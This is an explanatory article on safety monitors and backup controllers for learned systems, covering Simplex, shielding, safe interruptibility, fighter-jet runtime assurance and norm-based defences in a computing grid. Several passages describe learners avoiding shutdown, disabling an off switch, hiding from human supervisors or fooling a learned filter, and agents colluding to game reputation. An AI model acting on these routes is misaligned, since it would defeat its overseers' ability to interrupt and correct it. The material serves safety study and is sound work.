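The checker can enforce only the conditions people have written down. Proposal A makes robot 3 drill and robot 1 tighten, so parts must now travel from robot 3 to robot 2 to robot 1. If the carts keep to their old routes, each part reaches the screwdriver before the drill. Both conditions of the 2013 invariant still hold, because neither covers the carts.

Nafz and colleagues deliberately left the routes out of this example, but their fuller models include them. One added condition is that if a robot passes parts to another, the second must have a role that accepts parts from the first. Without this condition, the robots' own contracts would still prevent faulty work, such as tightening a screw that isn't there, but the cell might not finish any parts.

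An omission like this is more likely to cause trouble when the search uses the checker's feedback. An evolutionary algorithm that scores allocations by how many conditions they violate will rank an allocation with impossible routes as highly as one with good routes. A better search algorithm will more quickly find allocations that pass, including those the designer forgot to exclude.

False sensor reports are harder to handle, because adding conditions doesn't help if the data are wrong. Suppose robot 3's drill bit snaps but its sensor still reports a working drill. The sensor data satisfy the invariant, so the observer reports no violation. The robot makes its drilling movements, and the part's record now includes "drill" although the part has no hole. The proven property still holds, because it concerns the order of the entries in the record. If the cell handles one part a minute and somebody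 inspects the parts once an hour, up to 60 could be faulty before anyone notices. A separate sensor that measures the hole would catch the first faulty part.

If the sensor instead reports a working drill as broken, the cell stops unnecessarily and loses a spare that it may need later.

### When no allocation passes

Each broken tool leaves fewer valid allocations. With robot 1's drill broken, four remain. If robot 2's drill breaks as well, only robot 3 can drill and two remain. If robot 3's drill also breaks, none remain and the cell has to wait for a mechanic.

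*Safety and dependability analysis of self-adaptive systems*, also by Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif (2006), shows how to find such combinations in advance. In the paper, a set of failures is "critical" if those failures alone can leave the system permanently unable to work. In the three-robot cell, if each robot does one task, no pair of broken tools is critical. Of the 84 possible combinations of three broken tools, six are critical, namely those in which the same tool is broken on all three robots or one robot's tools are all broken. A designer could use this result to decide which spare tools to keep in stock.

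To allow for such cases, the group requires that after every violation the controller eventually either restores the invariant or reaches a state in which a condition Θ, "no solution is possible", holds. How strict this requirement is depends on how the designer defines Θ. If Θ means that no valid allocation exists, the search algorithm has to find one whenever there is one. If it means only that the algorithm has found no solution, a program that gives up every time would meet the requirement.

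Even when a solution exists, the checker does not limit how long the cell spends outside the permitted states. Suppose the observer needs 2 seconds to detect a fault, each search takes 5 seconds and changing tools takes 30. If the first proposal passes, the cell resumes work after 37 seconds. If the checker rejects three proposals before accepting the fourth, the cell resumes after 52. To guarantee a maximum recovery time, engineers would have to analyse the search algorithm, which the checker was meant to make unnecessary.

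A production cell can usually wait because its robots can stand still safely. The 2013 chapter also applies the method to groups of small power plants, which can't just stop. They follow their old schedule until the controller has a new one, even though the old schedule no longer meets the invariant. A system that is unsafe both at a standstill and under its old settings would need something else, such as a backup controller, to take over.

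### Use since 2025

The Restore Invariant Approach seems to have had no major extension in 2025 or 2026, and no factory is known to have used it. Mathematicians regularly use the wider idea of checking untrusted results. Proof assistants such as Lean have a small core program that checks every step of a formal proof, so mathematicians can accept a proof from a language model without trusting the model. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, just as the Augsburg group had to decide whether its invariant should include the carts.

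## Learned controllers with a safe backup: what happens when the supervisor takes over

Unlike the Augsburg robots, a moving car or aircraft can't stand still while its controller looks for a valid plan, so something has to steer it when the supervisor rejects the main controller's proposed action. The Simplex architecture keeps a second, simpler controller ready for this. A monitor lets the capable but untrusted main controller run the machine, and switches to the simpler one while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

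Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the idea in the United States in the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) dealt with industrial software that has to stay reliable while engineers keep changing it. With a trusted backup in place, an engineer can install a new control program in a running plant without making the plant's safety depend on it. Sha argued in a 2001 article that a simple, reliable core matters more than having several different versions of a complex program, according to Foo's slides of the same name, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her doctoral thesis under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

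Today the untrusted controller is often a neural network. The parts of Simplex correspond to those of the observer/controller pattern, although the Simplex papers don't use "observer" and "controller" in the organic computing sense. The supervised system is the machine together with its untrusted controller, the monitor is the observer, and the switch and the backup together act as the pattern's controller.

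### When the monitor has to switch

The simplest backup controller for a car brakes as hard as possible. If the car travels at v metres per second and the brakes slow it by b metres per second every second, it stops after v²/(2b) metres. At 20 metres per second with b = 5, the car needs 40 metres. The backup can still prevent a crash while the nearest obstacle is further away than the stopping distance. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of such states the "recoverable region". It resembles the survival space in organic computing.

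A monitor that waits until the car leaves this region will act too late, because it makes a decision only once per period and the untrusted controller can do anything in between. Suppose the period T is half a second and the car can accelerate at a = 2. In the worst case, the car covers vT + aT²/2 metres before the next decision and reaches a speed of v + aT. The monitor can therefore leave the untrusted controller in charge only if the distance d to the obstacle satisfies

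d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, this gives 10.25 + 44.1, or about 54 metres. A monitor that used the 40-metre limit would let the car accelerate when it was 45 metres from the obstacle. Half a second later, the car would be 34.75 metres away and moving at 21 metres per second. Even with full braking, it would hit the obstacle at almost 10 metres per second.

The monitor can be less strict if it tests the action the controller proposes. At 52 metres, full acceleration fails the test, but coasting passes because it needs only 10 + 40 = 50 metres. Shortening the decision period to a tenth of a second also helps, because it reduces the worst-case distance from 54 metres to 43.

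For machines with more complicated movements, Phan and colleagues list three ways to apply the same test. The monitor can simulate the proposed action for one step, calculate every state the machine could reach within one step, or use a recoverable region that engineers have already shrunk by the largest possible one-step change in state.

### How Simplex differs from the organic computing design

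In the building with forty heaters, the controller delays a few thermostats and leaves the rest of the work to the thermostats. Simplex instead takes the untrusted controller out of the loop. Its supervisor doesn't learn and isn't designed to improve performance, so engineers only have to verify the monitor and the backup once. The backup doesn't have to do the same job as the controller it replaces, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental. For example, a delivery robot's backup may only be able to stop the robot.

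A Simplex machine should also respond differently to losing its supervisor. Richter wanted the supervised system to keep working if the observer and controller failed. A Simplex machine would also keep working without its monitor, but under an untrusted controller, so it should switch to the backup if the monitor fails.

In the original Simplex design, the untrusted controller stays disabled after a takeover until a person turns it back on. This suits a faulty software upgrade better than a neural network, which may make one bad proposal an hour but perform far better than the backup the rest of the time.

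### Retraining the network while the backup drives

Neural Simplex corrects the network's mistake while the backup controller is running, and it returns control to the network automatically. Only the network learns. The monitor receives the full state of the machine and the network's proposed action, and it can intervene only by switching controllers.

While the backup is in control, the network keeps proposing actions, but they are not carried out. At every step, a simulation calculates what the proposed action would have done. If it would have taken the system out of the recoverable region, the network receives a large negative reward. Otherwise, the reward is based on performance. The training algorithm stores the result and updates the network. Phan and colleagues add random noise to the proposals so that the stored examples cover more possibilities. They also keep the examples from the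 original training, which makes the updates more stable. They could have trained the network to copy the backup, but it might then have performed as poorly as the backup.

To regain control, the network must pass a stricter test than the one it failed, since otherwise the two controllers could alternate at every step. In one version, the monitor simulates the network for ten steps and returns control only if no takeover would be necessary. In another, the monitor waits until the machine is well away from the switching point.

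The monitor keeps checking every action afterwards, so safety doesn't depend on successful retraining. A bad update leads to another takeover. SILKE corrects the learning step, whereas Neural Simplex accepts any update and checks the resulting actions.

Retraining also has to keep up with the machine. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a later design with online retraining. When timed on a laptop, retraining finished an average of 0.285 milliseconds after the machine was ready to return control, less than a tenth of a control period.

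### A rover among obstacles

Phan and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rover, a disc with a radius of 10 centimetres that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 metres per second, from which it can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared and stop in 0.2 metres. The monitor adds a safety margin of 0.2 metres to this stopping distance, plus one centimetre for anything that sticks out between two sensors. At top speed, it therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. It returns control once every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The backup controller brakes to a stop, picks a safe direction at random and drives off.

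The network first trained for 5 million steps. Its reward was −20,000 for an action that required a takeover and +10,000 for reaching the target. On every other step, it lost one point plus 20 points per metre from the target. The group then ran the complete system from 10,000 random starting positions. The backup took over in 456 of these runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one update to the network per step. It kept the rover safe but was slow, driving for about 156 steps per affected run, compared with the 139 steps that the original network needed for an average run.

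To measure what the network had learned, the group tested it without the monitor or the backup from the same 1,000 starting positions each time:

| Network | Runs with an action requiring takeover | Runs out of time | Runs that reached the target | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| After 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
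| After 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| After 71,000 more updates of ordinary training | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| After 3 million more updates of ordinary training | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

The 71,000 retraining updates achieved more than 3 million updates of ordinary training did. Phan and colleagues explain that retraining concentrates on situations close to the switching point, where the network makes its dangerous mistakes, while ordinary training starts each run at a random place.

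The paper's claim that performance rose with the number of updates is only partly true. After 20,000 updates, the average return was lower than before retraining, and more runs timed out. Performance can also vary a lot during ordinary training, where 71,000 extra updates cut the number of successful runs from 865 to 668. The paper gives one result per row and no spread over repeated training, so part of the gain may be luck. The obstacles also stood in the same places during training and testing. The best network still needed a takeover in 8 of 1,000 runs, so it could not do without the monitor.

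### An insulin pump whose backup is "off"

An artificial pancreas delivers insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. It should keep blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre, and low glucose is the more urgent danger. The controller cannot take back insulin it has delivered, so its strongest safety measure is to turn off the pump. Phan and colleagues used turning off the pump as the backup. Before each dose, the monitor simulates how far glucose would fall if the pump delivered the dose and then stayed off. If the simulated level drops below 4, the backup takes over.

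The group deliberately stopped the network's initial training early, after 107,000 steps, so that it would make mistakes. In 10,000 simulated runs, takeovers occurred in 250 of the first 400 and in none of the rest. Without the monitor, the original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, on average after about 217 steps. The retrained network completed all 1,000 runs of 500 steps without proposing one, and its average return rose from 824 to 2,402.

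The paper reports 61 updates to the network. However, its method makes one update for every step under the backup, and 250 runs had at least one such step, which implies at least 250 updates. Phan and colleagues do not explain the difference.

The simulated patient was also much easier to treat than a real one. The model covers only the periods between meals and contains no randomness. The controller also receives the amount of insulin in the patient's tissue and blood, which a glucose sensor does not measure. The monitor enforces only the lower glucose limit. High glucose reduces the network's reward but never triggers a takeover, and turning off the pump would raise glucose further.

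### Shielding: replacing single actions

A shield intervenes for one action at a time and leaves the next to the learner. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before learning starts, from a formal safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield can either give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace the learner's choice only when it is unsafe. In the second arrangement, the learner can rank several actions, and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

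Their simplest example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, each valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add up to 6 litres before the learner may close it again, and closing it can lower the level by up to 3 litres before the learner may reopen it. To leave a one-litre margin at each end, the shield prevents the learner from opening the valve above 93 litres and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

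A program works out these limits by treating the problem as a game in which the environment picks the worst possible flows and the learner picks valve settings. It finds every state from which the learner can stay safe for ever, and the shield blocks any action that could lead out of this set. The set has the same purpose as the recoverable region in Simplex, but a shield needs no separate backup controller, because every state in the set has at least one safe action. The game for the tank has 602 states, and the program computed the shield in less than a second.

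In a simulated driving task, the shielded learner never hit a wall, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Shielded learners also reached good behaviour faster in the tank and in some grid mazes, partly because one intervention can update the scores of several actions. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation of two rules about when a submarine must surface, without changing the learner's performance. The mazes were a favourable test because the shield had an exact model of them.

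### What a learner learns from being overridden

When a shield replaces an action, the designer has to decide what reward to assign to the original action. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The learner can receive a penalty for the unsafe action, or it can credit that action with the reward from the safe replacement. The second option gives the learner no reason to avoid unsafe actions. Even a penalty does not guarantee that it will stop choosing them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

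Phan and colleagues measured how much a learner can come to depend on its supervisor. They trained controllers to balance a simulated pendulum for a million steps. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action and trained only on the replacement. In the other, they penalised the original action and then ended the run safely. They then tested both without a supervisor from 1,000 starting positions. The learners trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average, and those trained with penalties never did. The penalties may not explain the whole difference, because only the penalised learners' runs ended after a mistake. Still, a learner that never sees the results of its bad choices has little chance to learn that they are bad.

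A penalty gives the learner a reason to avoid takeovers, which can also cause problems. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to switch it off and carry it in. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although nobody intended to discourage outdoor work. For the same reason, a learner could learn to disable its off switch.

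How a learner reacts to being overridden depends on which action its learning rule uses to value a situation. Suppose a robot can pass through a place where "continue" is worth 10 and "stop" is worth 0, or take a detour worth 7. A supervisor forces it to stop half the times it reaches the place. Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, calculates a situation's value from the best action available there. The place is therefore valued at 10, and the robot keeps taking that route. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the robot actually takes next. This gives the place a value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot takes the detour. When a reward arrives only after several actions, XCS uses the best available action, as Q-learning does.

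Sarsa's value is more accurate as long as the interruptions continue, because the robot earns only 5 on average by going through, while Q-learning's value is correct for a world without interruptions. Which value the operator should prefer depends on why the supervisor intervenes. If it stops the robot because visitors are in the building this week, the robot shouldn't learn to avoid that route. But if it stops the robot just before collisions, the operator wants the robot to learn to keep away, which is why Neural Simplex penalises takeovers.

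The penalty is safest when the learner can avoid a takeover only by avoiding the danger. The rover's monitor measures the distance to obstacles, so the rover has to stay away from them. A robot with a human supervisor could instead avoid takeovers by learning to work where nobody is watching. A monitor that is itself a neural network can also be fooled. In a 2018 experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, a learner found inputs that fooled the learned filter meant to block its harmful actions.

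### A guarantee that requires the button to fail

Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if its own choices eventually become as good as those of a learner that nobody will interrupt again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy, meaning the rule by which the robot picks its actions. The probability that the robot takes action a in state s is then

θ · I(s) · πᴵᴺᵀ(a|s) + (1 − θ · I(s)) · π(a|s)

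π is the learner's policy, and πᴵᴺᵀ is the policy the supervisor imposes. I(s) specifies whether an interruption should start in state s, and θ is the probability that the interruption takes effect.

They prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible if several conditions hold. The environment must have a finite number of states, and the learner must be able to get from any state to any other. Rewards must stay within fixed limits. The learning rates must shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. The learner's own random trials must fade away, yet it must still try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. θ must also approach 1.

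Ordinary Sarsa fails under these conditions, but a slightly modified version, Safe-Sarsa, works. When the supervisor forces an action, Safe-Sarsa updates its values with an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead. If the robot in the example would choose "continue" 95 per cent of the time when left alone, Safe-Sarsa values the place at 9.5 and the robot no longer takes the detour. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data can also bias the learner. For example, if the supervisor mostly stops runs that are about to end badly, the remaining runs will make the place look too safe.

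The condition on θ is awkward for a safety monitor because it requires some interruptions to have no effect. Otherwise, the robot could never try the blocked action and learn its value. One schedule that satisfies the theorem is θ = 1 − 1/log t, where t is the number of steps so far. After 1,000 steps, about 14 per cent of the supervisor's interruptions would have no effect, and after a million steps about 7 per cent. A smaller constant in the formula would reduce these figures, but not to zero. This may be acceptable for a robot that people carry in from the rain, but not for a car about to hit a wall. Neural Simplex avoids the conflict by testing the forbidden actions in a simulation, although the theorem does not cover this method.

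The theorem also describes only long-run behavior, and gives no limit on how biased the learner may be after a day or a year. It applies to learners that keep a separate value for each state and action. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust the policy directly can be made safe as easily. They also leave scheduled interruptions for later work. A robot that people switch off at 2 a.m. every night should not resist, but it should take the shutdown into account so that it can finish or secure its work beforehand.

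### When the model of the machine is wrong

The monitor's calculations depend on the accuracy of its model. On a wet road, the car's brakes might slow it by only 3 metres per second every second instead of 5. If the monitor takes over at 20 metres per second with 50 metres left, the car hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second, even though the backup works as designed. Engineers can assume wet brakes at all times, but the worst-case switching distance then grows from 54 metres to about 84, and on dry days the monitor will interrupt a lot of harmless driving.

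Retraining in Neural Simplex won't reveal a mistake in the model, because the training simulation and the monitor both rely on that model. The number of takeovers would fall as the network learned to satisfy a faulty test. The guarantee for a shield has a similar gap. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the learner, so the guarantee no longer holds after that point. Such behaviour does prove that the model is wrong, so operators could use it as an alarm.

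Test pilots face this problem because they often fly an aircraft to find out how it behaves. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) proposes a monitor that uses simulated flights to learn when a manoeuvre is likely to break a limit, and warns the pilot in time. Its calibration gives the warnings a statistical basis, but only for aircraft that behave like the simulated ones.

### Flight tests on a fighter jet

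Some military aircraft already have a backup of the Simplex kind. Their automatic ground collision avoidance system predicts the flight path and, if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The general method of pairing a monitor with a trusted fallback is called runtime assurance. In civil aviation, the ASTM International standard F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, describes how to use it to keep complex aircraft software within safe limits.

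*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a less abrupt form of takeover on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. In 14 tests in September 2024, a human pilot acted as the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits enforced by the system, called Guardrails. Depending on the test, these limits included an altitude range of 18,700 to 22,700 feet, a boundary the aircraft had to stay on one side of, and a range of 0.2 to 4 g, where 1 g is normal weight.

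The backup manoeuvre is a level turn of 180 degrees. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) · u_pilot + λ · u_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

The constant β sets how early the backup gains influence as the margin h shrinks. The backup's weight is about 14 per cent when βh is 2 and 61 per cent when βh is 0.5, and it has full control when h reaches zero.

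The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary throughout, but slightly exceeded the g limits. In the model, the aircraft followed each command with a simple delay, while the real one overshot. The model also represented the aircraft as a single point and left out wind. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding a margin or using a better model of the control system.

Guardrails was also sometimes overcautious. It began to act well above the altitude floor, and when the pilot kept pushing down, the aircraft bobbed. Each time the backup raised it, the pilot regained influence and pushed it down again. Giving the backup more weight would reduce the bobbing, but the group wanted the pilot to keep some control near the limits.

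Singletary heads 3Laws, a company that develops this kind of safety software, so independent tests would be valuable. The flights also involved no learned controller. They show that a blended takeover can work on a fast aircraft, but not how a learner would change after hundreds of takeovers.

### What the backup cannot do

The quality of the backup determines how early the monitor has to act. An aircraft at speed V and bank angle φ turns with a radius of V²/(g · tan φ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 200 metres per second, a bank of 60 degrees gives a radius of about 2.4 kilometres, and a bank of 75 degrees gives about 1.1 kilometres. A backup limited to the gentler turn would have to start more than a kilometre earlier. But the steeper turn puts 3.9 g on the pilot, just below the limit in the tests.

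Some backups are also safe only for a while. Turning off an insulin pump prevents low glucose for the next few hours, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot go without insulin for long. An aircraft that turns back needs free airspace behind it. If the untrusted controller isn't fit to return before the backup stops being safe, a person or a second backup has to take over.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, still builds runtime assurance on Simplex, shielding and fast calculations of reachable states, with a verified safe controller as backup. Relying on that backup limits how much a better learned controller can achieve. A skilled network driving at 20 metres per second might be able to swerve around an obstacle 30 metres ahead, but if the backup can only brake, the monitor will take over long before the network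 can swerve.

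## A shared computing grid: participants who exploit the rules

The Trusted Desktop Grid is a network in which people's computers do work for one another, such as rendering the frames of an animated film. On each computer, a program called an agent hands out its user's work and accepts work from others. The grid has no single owner, unlike a car or a factory cell, where one owner controls the whole machine and a supervisor can therefore override its settings. Jan Kantert, Lukas Klejnowski, Yvonne Bernard, Sarah Edenhofer, Sven Tomforde, Christian Müller-Schloer and colleagues studied the grid within organic computing, mostly in simulation.

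The agents are the supervised system. They can join or leave at any time, adapt their behaviour to suit their users, and lie. The observer/controller, which the group calls the Norm Manager, cannot read or rewrite an agent's program. It can only observe how agents treat one another and change the shared norms, which are rules with rewards and sanctions.

### What agents gain, and how they cheat

An agent's benefit from the grid is its speed-up:

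σ = time to do the job alone / time to do it with the grid's help

If a job has ten parts of one hour each, an agent working alone needs ten hours. If ten other agents take one part each and return it within 1.25 hours, the speed-up is 8. The job isn't finished until the slowest partner returns its part, so one partner that takes five hours reduces the speed-up to 2. An agent whose speed-up falls below 1 would do better to leave the grid.

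Honest agents, which the group calls "adaptive", work for others that have a good reputation, and become choosier when they are busy. Freeriders hand out work but refuse to do any. Egoists accept work and return fake results. Cunning agents behave well until they have a good reputation, then cheat until they have almost lost it.

After each interaction, agents rate their partners between −1 and 1. They prefer partners with a good reputation and refuse to work for those with a negative one. In *Using Trust to reduce wasteful computation in open Desktop Grid Systems*, Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues used such trust-based rules to improve the performance of cooperative agents and reduce that of uncooperative ones.

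The way the grid calculates reputation can itself discourage useful work. Kantert, Edenhofer and colleagues (2015), in *Defending Autonomous Agents Against Attacks in Multi-Agent Systems Using Norms*, averaged an agent's recent ratings. Kantert (2018), in *Guided Self-Organisation in Open Distributed Systems*, points out that an agent with three ratings of 1 has a perfect average, but three more good ratings of 0.5 lower it to 0.75. An agent that wants to protect its reputation would therefore refuse the less valuable jobs. His doctoral thesis replaces the average with

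τ = (P − N) / (P + N)

P and N are the weighted totals of good and bad ratings, with recent ratings counting more. Another good rating can no longer lower the reputation τ. However, the formula does not account for the amount of evidence, so unless newcomers start with some bad ratings, one small favour earns the same perfect reputation as a thousand completed jobs.

### Steering agents through norms

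The Norm Manager's observer builds a graph in which each agent is a point and each trust relationship is an arrow. Freeriders have few incoming arrows because they have done no work for anyone, while honest agents have similar numbers of incoming and outgoing arrows. Clustering programs use measures like these to group agents that behave alike, and other programs look for groups whose members trust one another. Agents can falsify the ratings the observer relies on, so it has to compare many ratings.

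The controller then decides whether to change a norm. Under one of the usual norms, an agent gains reputation when it returns finished work. Under another, it loses reputation when it refuses a job, unless the requester's reputation is at or below a limit α. Newcomers start with a small positive reputation, normally above α, so others have a reason to work for them.

*Influence of Norms on Decision Making in Trusted Desktop Grid Systems* (Kantert, Klejnowski and colleagues, 2014) proposed writing the grid's implicit rules down as explicit norms so that learning agents could understand what others expected of them. Agents can break a norm and accept the bad ratings. They enforce the norms themselves because the Norm Manager cannot punish anyone directly.

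In Kantert's design, the controller can also learn, using reinforcement learning to choose which norms to activate and what values to give them, but only from norms that designers have already written. In the grid experiments below, the researchers fixed the norm change and its timing in advance. The results therefore show how well the norms work, but not whether the controller could learn to use them.

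### From overload to a trust breakdown

If many freeriders join the grid at once, honest agents accept their jobs because the freeriders' starting reputation is above α. Queues grow and everyone waits longer for results. The honest agents soon notice that the freeriders never do any work in return, and stop working for them.

Every refusal now earns an honest agent a bad rating. If it has completed 10 jobs rated 1 each and refused 15 jobs from freeriders, who rated it −1 each time, its average is −0.2. Other honest agents see its negative reputation and refuse its jobs. It rates them badly in return, so their reputations fall too. In the end, nobody can tell honest agents from freeriders, and each agent works alone with a speed-up of 1. The group calls this a "trust breakdown".

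This can happen even when every agent acts reasonably, and no agent can detect it from its own few contacts. The 2015 paper describes recovery as slow, while Kantert's later thesis concludes that such systems usually do not recover by themselves.

The Norm Manager can detect the pattern across the whole grid. It sorts agents by whether their reputation is above 0.5, between 0 and 0.5, or below 0. If nearly all are in the lowest group, trust has probably broken down. Reputation is then a poor guide to which agents are honest, but the trust graph still helps identify them because honest agents continue to trust partners that have worked for them.

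To stop the decline early, the Norm Manager raises α above the newcomers' starting reputation. Honest agents can then refuse the freeriders without a penalty. In the example, the 15 refusals would no longer count, and the agent's average would stay at 1. After a full breakdown, the Norm Manager also relaxes other obligations and reputation limits so that agents can resume work with partners they trust. Kantert writes that the grid recovered in this way but gives no figures for the recovery. He measured how quickly the grid isolates attackers, and isolating them should prevent a breakdown.

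Agents can also protect themselves by forming closed groups. *Trusted Community*, by Klejnowski, Bernard and colleagues, describes groups of agents with strong mutual trust and an elected manager. Members agree to work for one another and can skip some safety checks, and the manager expels those that cheat. But these groups can form only among agents that already trust one another, so they are little help once trust has collapsed.

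### Newcomers without a record

Kantert tested the higher limit on a grid of 200 honest agents. In separate experiments, he added 100 freeriders, 100 egoists or 100 more honest agents, and he repeated each experiment 1,000 times. He measured how long attackers took to fall to a speed-up of 1 or less, and how long honest newcomers took to reach an acceptable speed-up. The table gives the averages in ticks, the simulation's unit of time. One job takes 1,600 ticks.

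| Newcomers | Normal load, usual limit | Normal load, higher limit | Low load, usual limit | Low load, higher limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeriders | 8,842 | 1,931 | not isolated by 145,000 | 8,038 |
| Egoists | 3,034 | 1,609 | 41,178 | 1,600 |
| Honest agents | 6,722 | 8,946 | 6,837 | 18,375 |

The higher limit cut the average time to isolate freeriders by 78 per cent under normal load. Under low load, the grid never isolated them without the higher limit, probably because agents with little to do are less selective about whose jobs they accept.

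The averages for egoists are harder to interpret. Under normal load, the mean and spread fit exactly if 10 of the 1,000 runs reached the limit of 145,000 ticks and the other 990 ended after a single job. Under low load, the mean and spread fit if 276 runs reached the limit. So the norm prevented occasional complete failures but made no difference in a typical run. Kantert's statement that egoists mostly escaped isolation under low load doesn't match his figures.

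The stricter norm also reduces the advantage of leaving the grid and returning under a new name, but it delays honest newcomers. They needed 33 per cent longer to establish themselves under normal load and 169 per cent longer under low load. Kantert therefore recommends the norm only during attacks.

These times are also a best case, because the norm changed the moment the attack began, and a real observer would need time to notice the attack. In another experiment, with cunning agents, detection took about 25,000 ticks on average. If detecting freeriders took that long under normal load, the grid would usually have isolated them before the norm changed.

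### Agents that behave well only while it pays

Cunning agents can avoid isolation by keeping their reputation just high enough for others to accept their work. In Kantert's test, 50 cunning agents joined 100 honest ones. He ran the experiment 100 times for 300,000 ticks, with and without a new norm that let agents refuse work from partners that behaved inconsistently.

| Situation | Average speed-up of honest agents | Average speed-up of cunning agents |
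|---|---|---|
| No attackers | 11.74 | – |
| Attackers, usual norms | 5.29 | 5.23 |
| Attackers, new norm after 100,000 ticks | 6.75 | 2.49 |

Under the usual norms, the cunning agents gained as much from the grid as the honest ones while doing much less work. The observer identified them in every run, but Kantert had set up the observer's classifier to recognise only cunning agents, and he doesn't report how often it would raise a false alarm in a grid without any.

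By the end of every run with the new norm, the cunning agents' speed-up was below 1, so they no longer gained anything from taking part. The honest agents recovered only partly. Their average speed-up of 6.75 includes the first 100,000 ticks, before the norm changed. If their speed-up was 5.29 during that time, it averaged about 7.5 afterwards, so they regained roughly a third of what they had lost.

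Kantert measures consistency with the formula

κ = 1 − s₊(1 − τ)² − s₋(1 + τ)²

Here s₊ and s₋ are the shares of good and bad ratings, weighted by their size, and the reputation τ is s₊ − s₋. Since the two shares add up to 1, the formula for the consistency κ always simplifies to κ = τ². For example, an agent with 90 per cent good ratings has a reputation of 0.8 and a consistency of 1 − 0.9 × 0.04 − 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.64, which is 0.8 squared.

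So the consistency value adds no information to the reputation. The new norm required a consistency above 0.8, which for an agent in good standing means a reputation above 0.89. The cunning agents averaged a consistency of about 0.06, equivalent to a reputation of around 0.25. The norm worked because it required a much better record, and raising the reputation limit would have had the same effect.

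The norm limits how much an agent can exploit the others but cannot stop it completely. An agent that understood the norm could still refuse roughly one job in twenty, because it would need only about 95 per cent good ratings. To detect an agent that alternates between long honest and dishonest periods, the observer would have to use the order of the ratings, which does not affect this formula.

The same limit can hurt an honest agent that is temporarily overloaded. If it refuses one job in ten and receives a bad rating each time, its consistency drops to 0.64 and others may turn it away. Kantert recognises that honest agents sometimes have to change their behaviour, and wants the Norm Manager to lift the norm once it has isolated the attackers. The experiment did not measure this harm. The honest agents had an average consistency of 0.9999, so they received almost no bad ratings even during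 the attack.

### Groups that support one another

Dishonest agents can also raise one another's reputations. If ten of them pretend to exchange work, each can collect nine good ratings per round, enough to offset nine equally strong complaints from outside. Honest agents that often work together form a similar cluster, so the observer also has to check how much trust a group receives from agents outside it.

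Kantert's most detailed tests of collusion involved agents that returned false results. He ran them on a computer cluster where 100 workers rendered film frames for one customer. Colluding workers all returned the same wrong frame to outvote the honest ones.

For comparison he used the method of BURP, a volunteer rendering project. It gives each frame to two randomly chosen workers and accepts the result if they match. Otherwise, it tries another pair. Kantert's method uses reputation to decide how many workers should compute each frame:

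f = 1.1τ + 3(1 − τ)

For a worker with a perfect reputation, f is 1.1, so the customer has a second worker check only about one frame in ten. With no attackers, this method completed 72 frames per second and BURP's completed 40. The ratio is almost exactly 2 to 1.1, so nearly all of the gain comes from skipping checks.

This level of trust was safe against workers that always cheated, once the customer had learned which ones to avoid. When Kantert raised the maximum number of copies from 3 to 5, almost all accepted frames were correct with up to half the workers colluding. When 60 per cent colluded, they won the votes, and their average reputation rose to 0.76 while that of honest workers fell to 0.24. BURP's method did slightly better with 60 per cent colluding.

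Workers that first built up a good reputation did more damage. In one test, 20 per cent of the workers behaved honestly for a minute and then began to return the same wrong frames. The share of correct frames fell to about 85 per cent and took about 1,400 seconds to recover. With a version that always used at least two workers, the share fell just as far but recovered in about 300 seconds. BURP's method averaged 96 per cent correct frames over the whole test.

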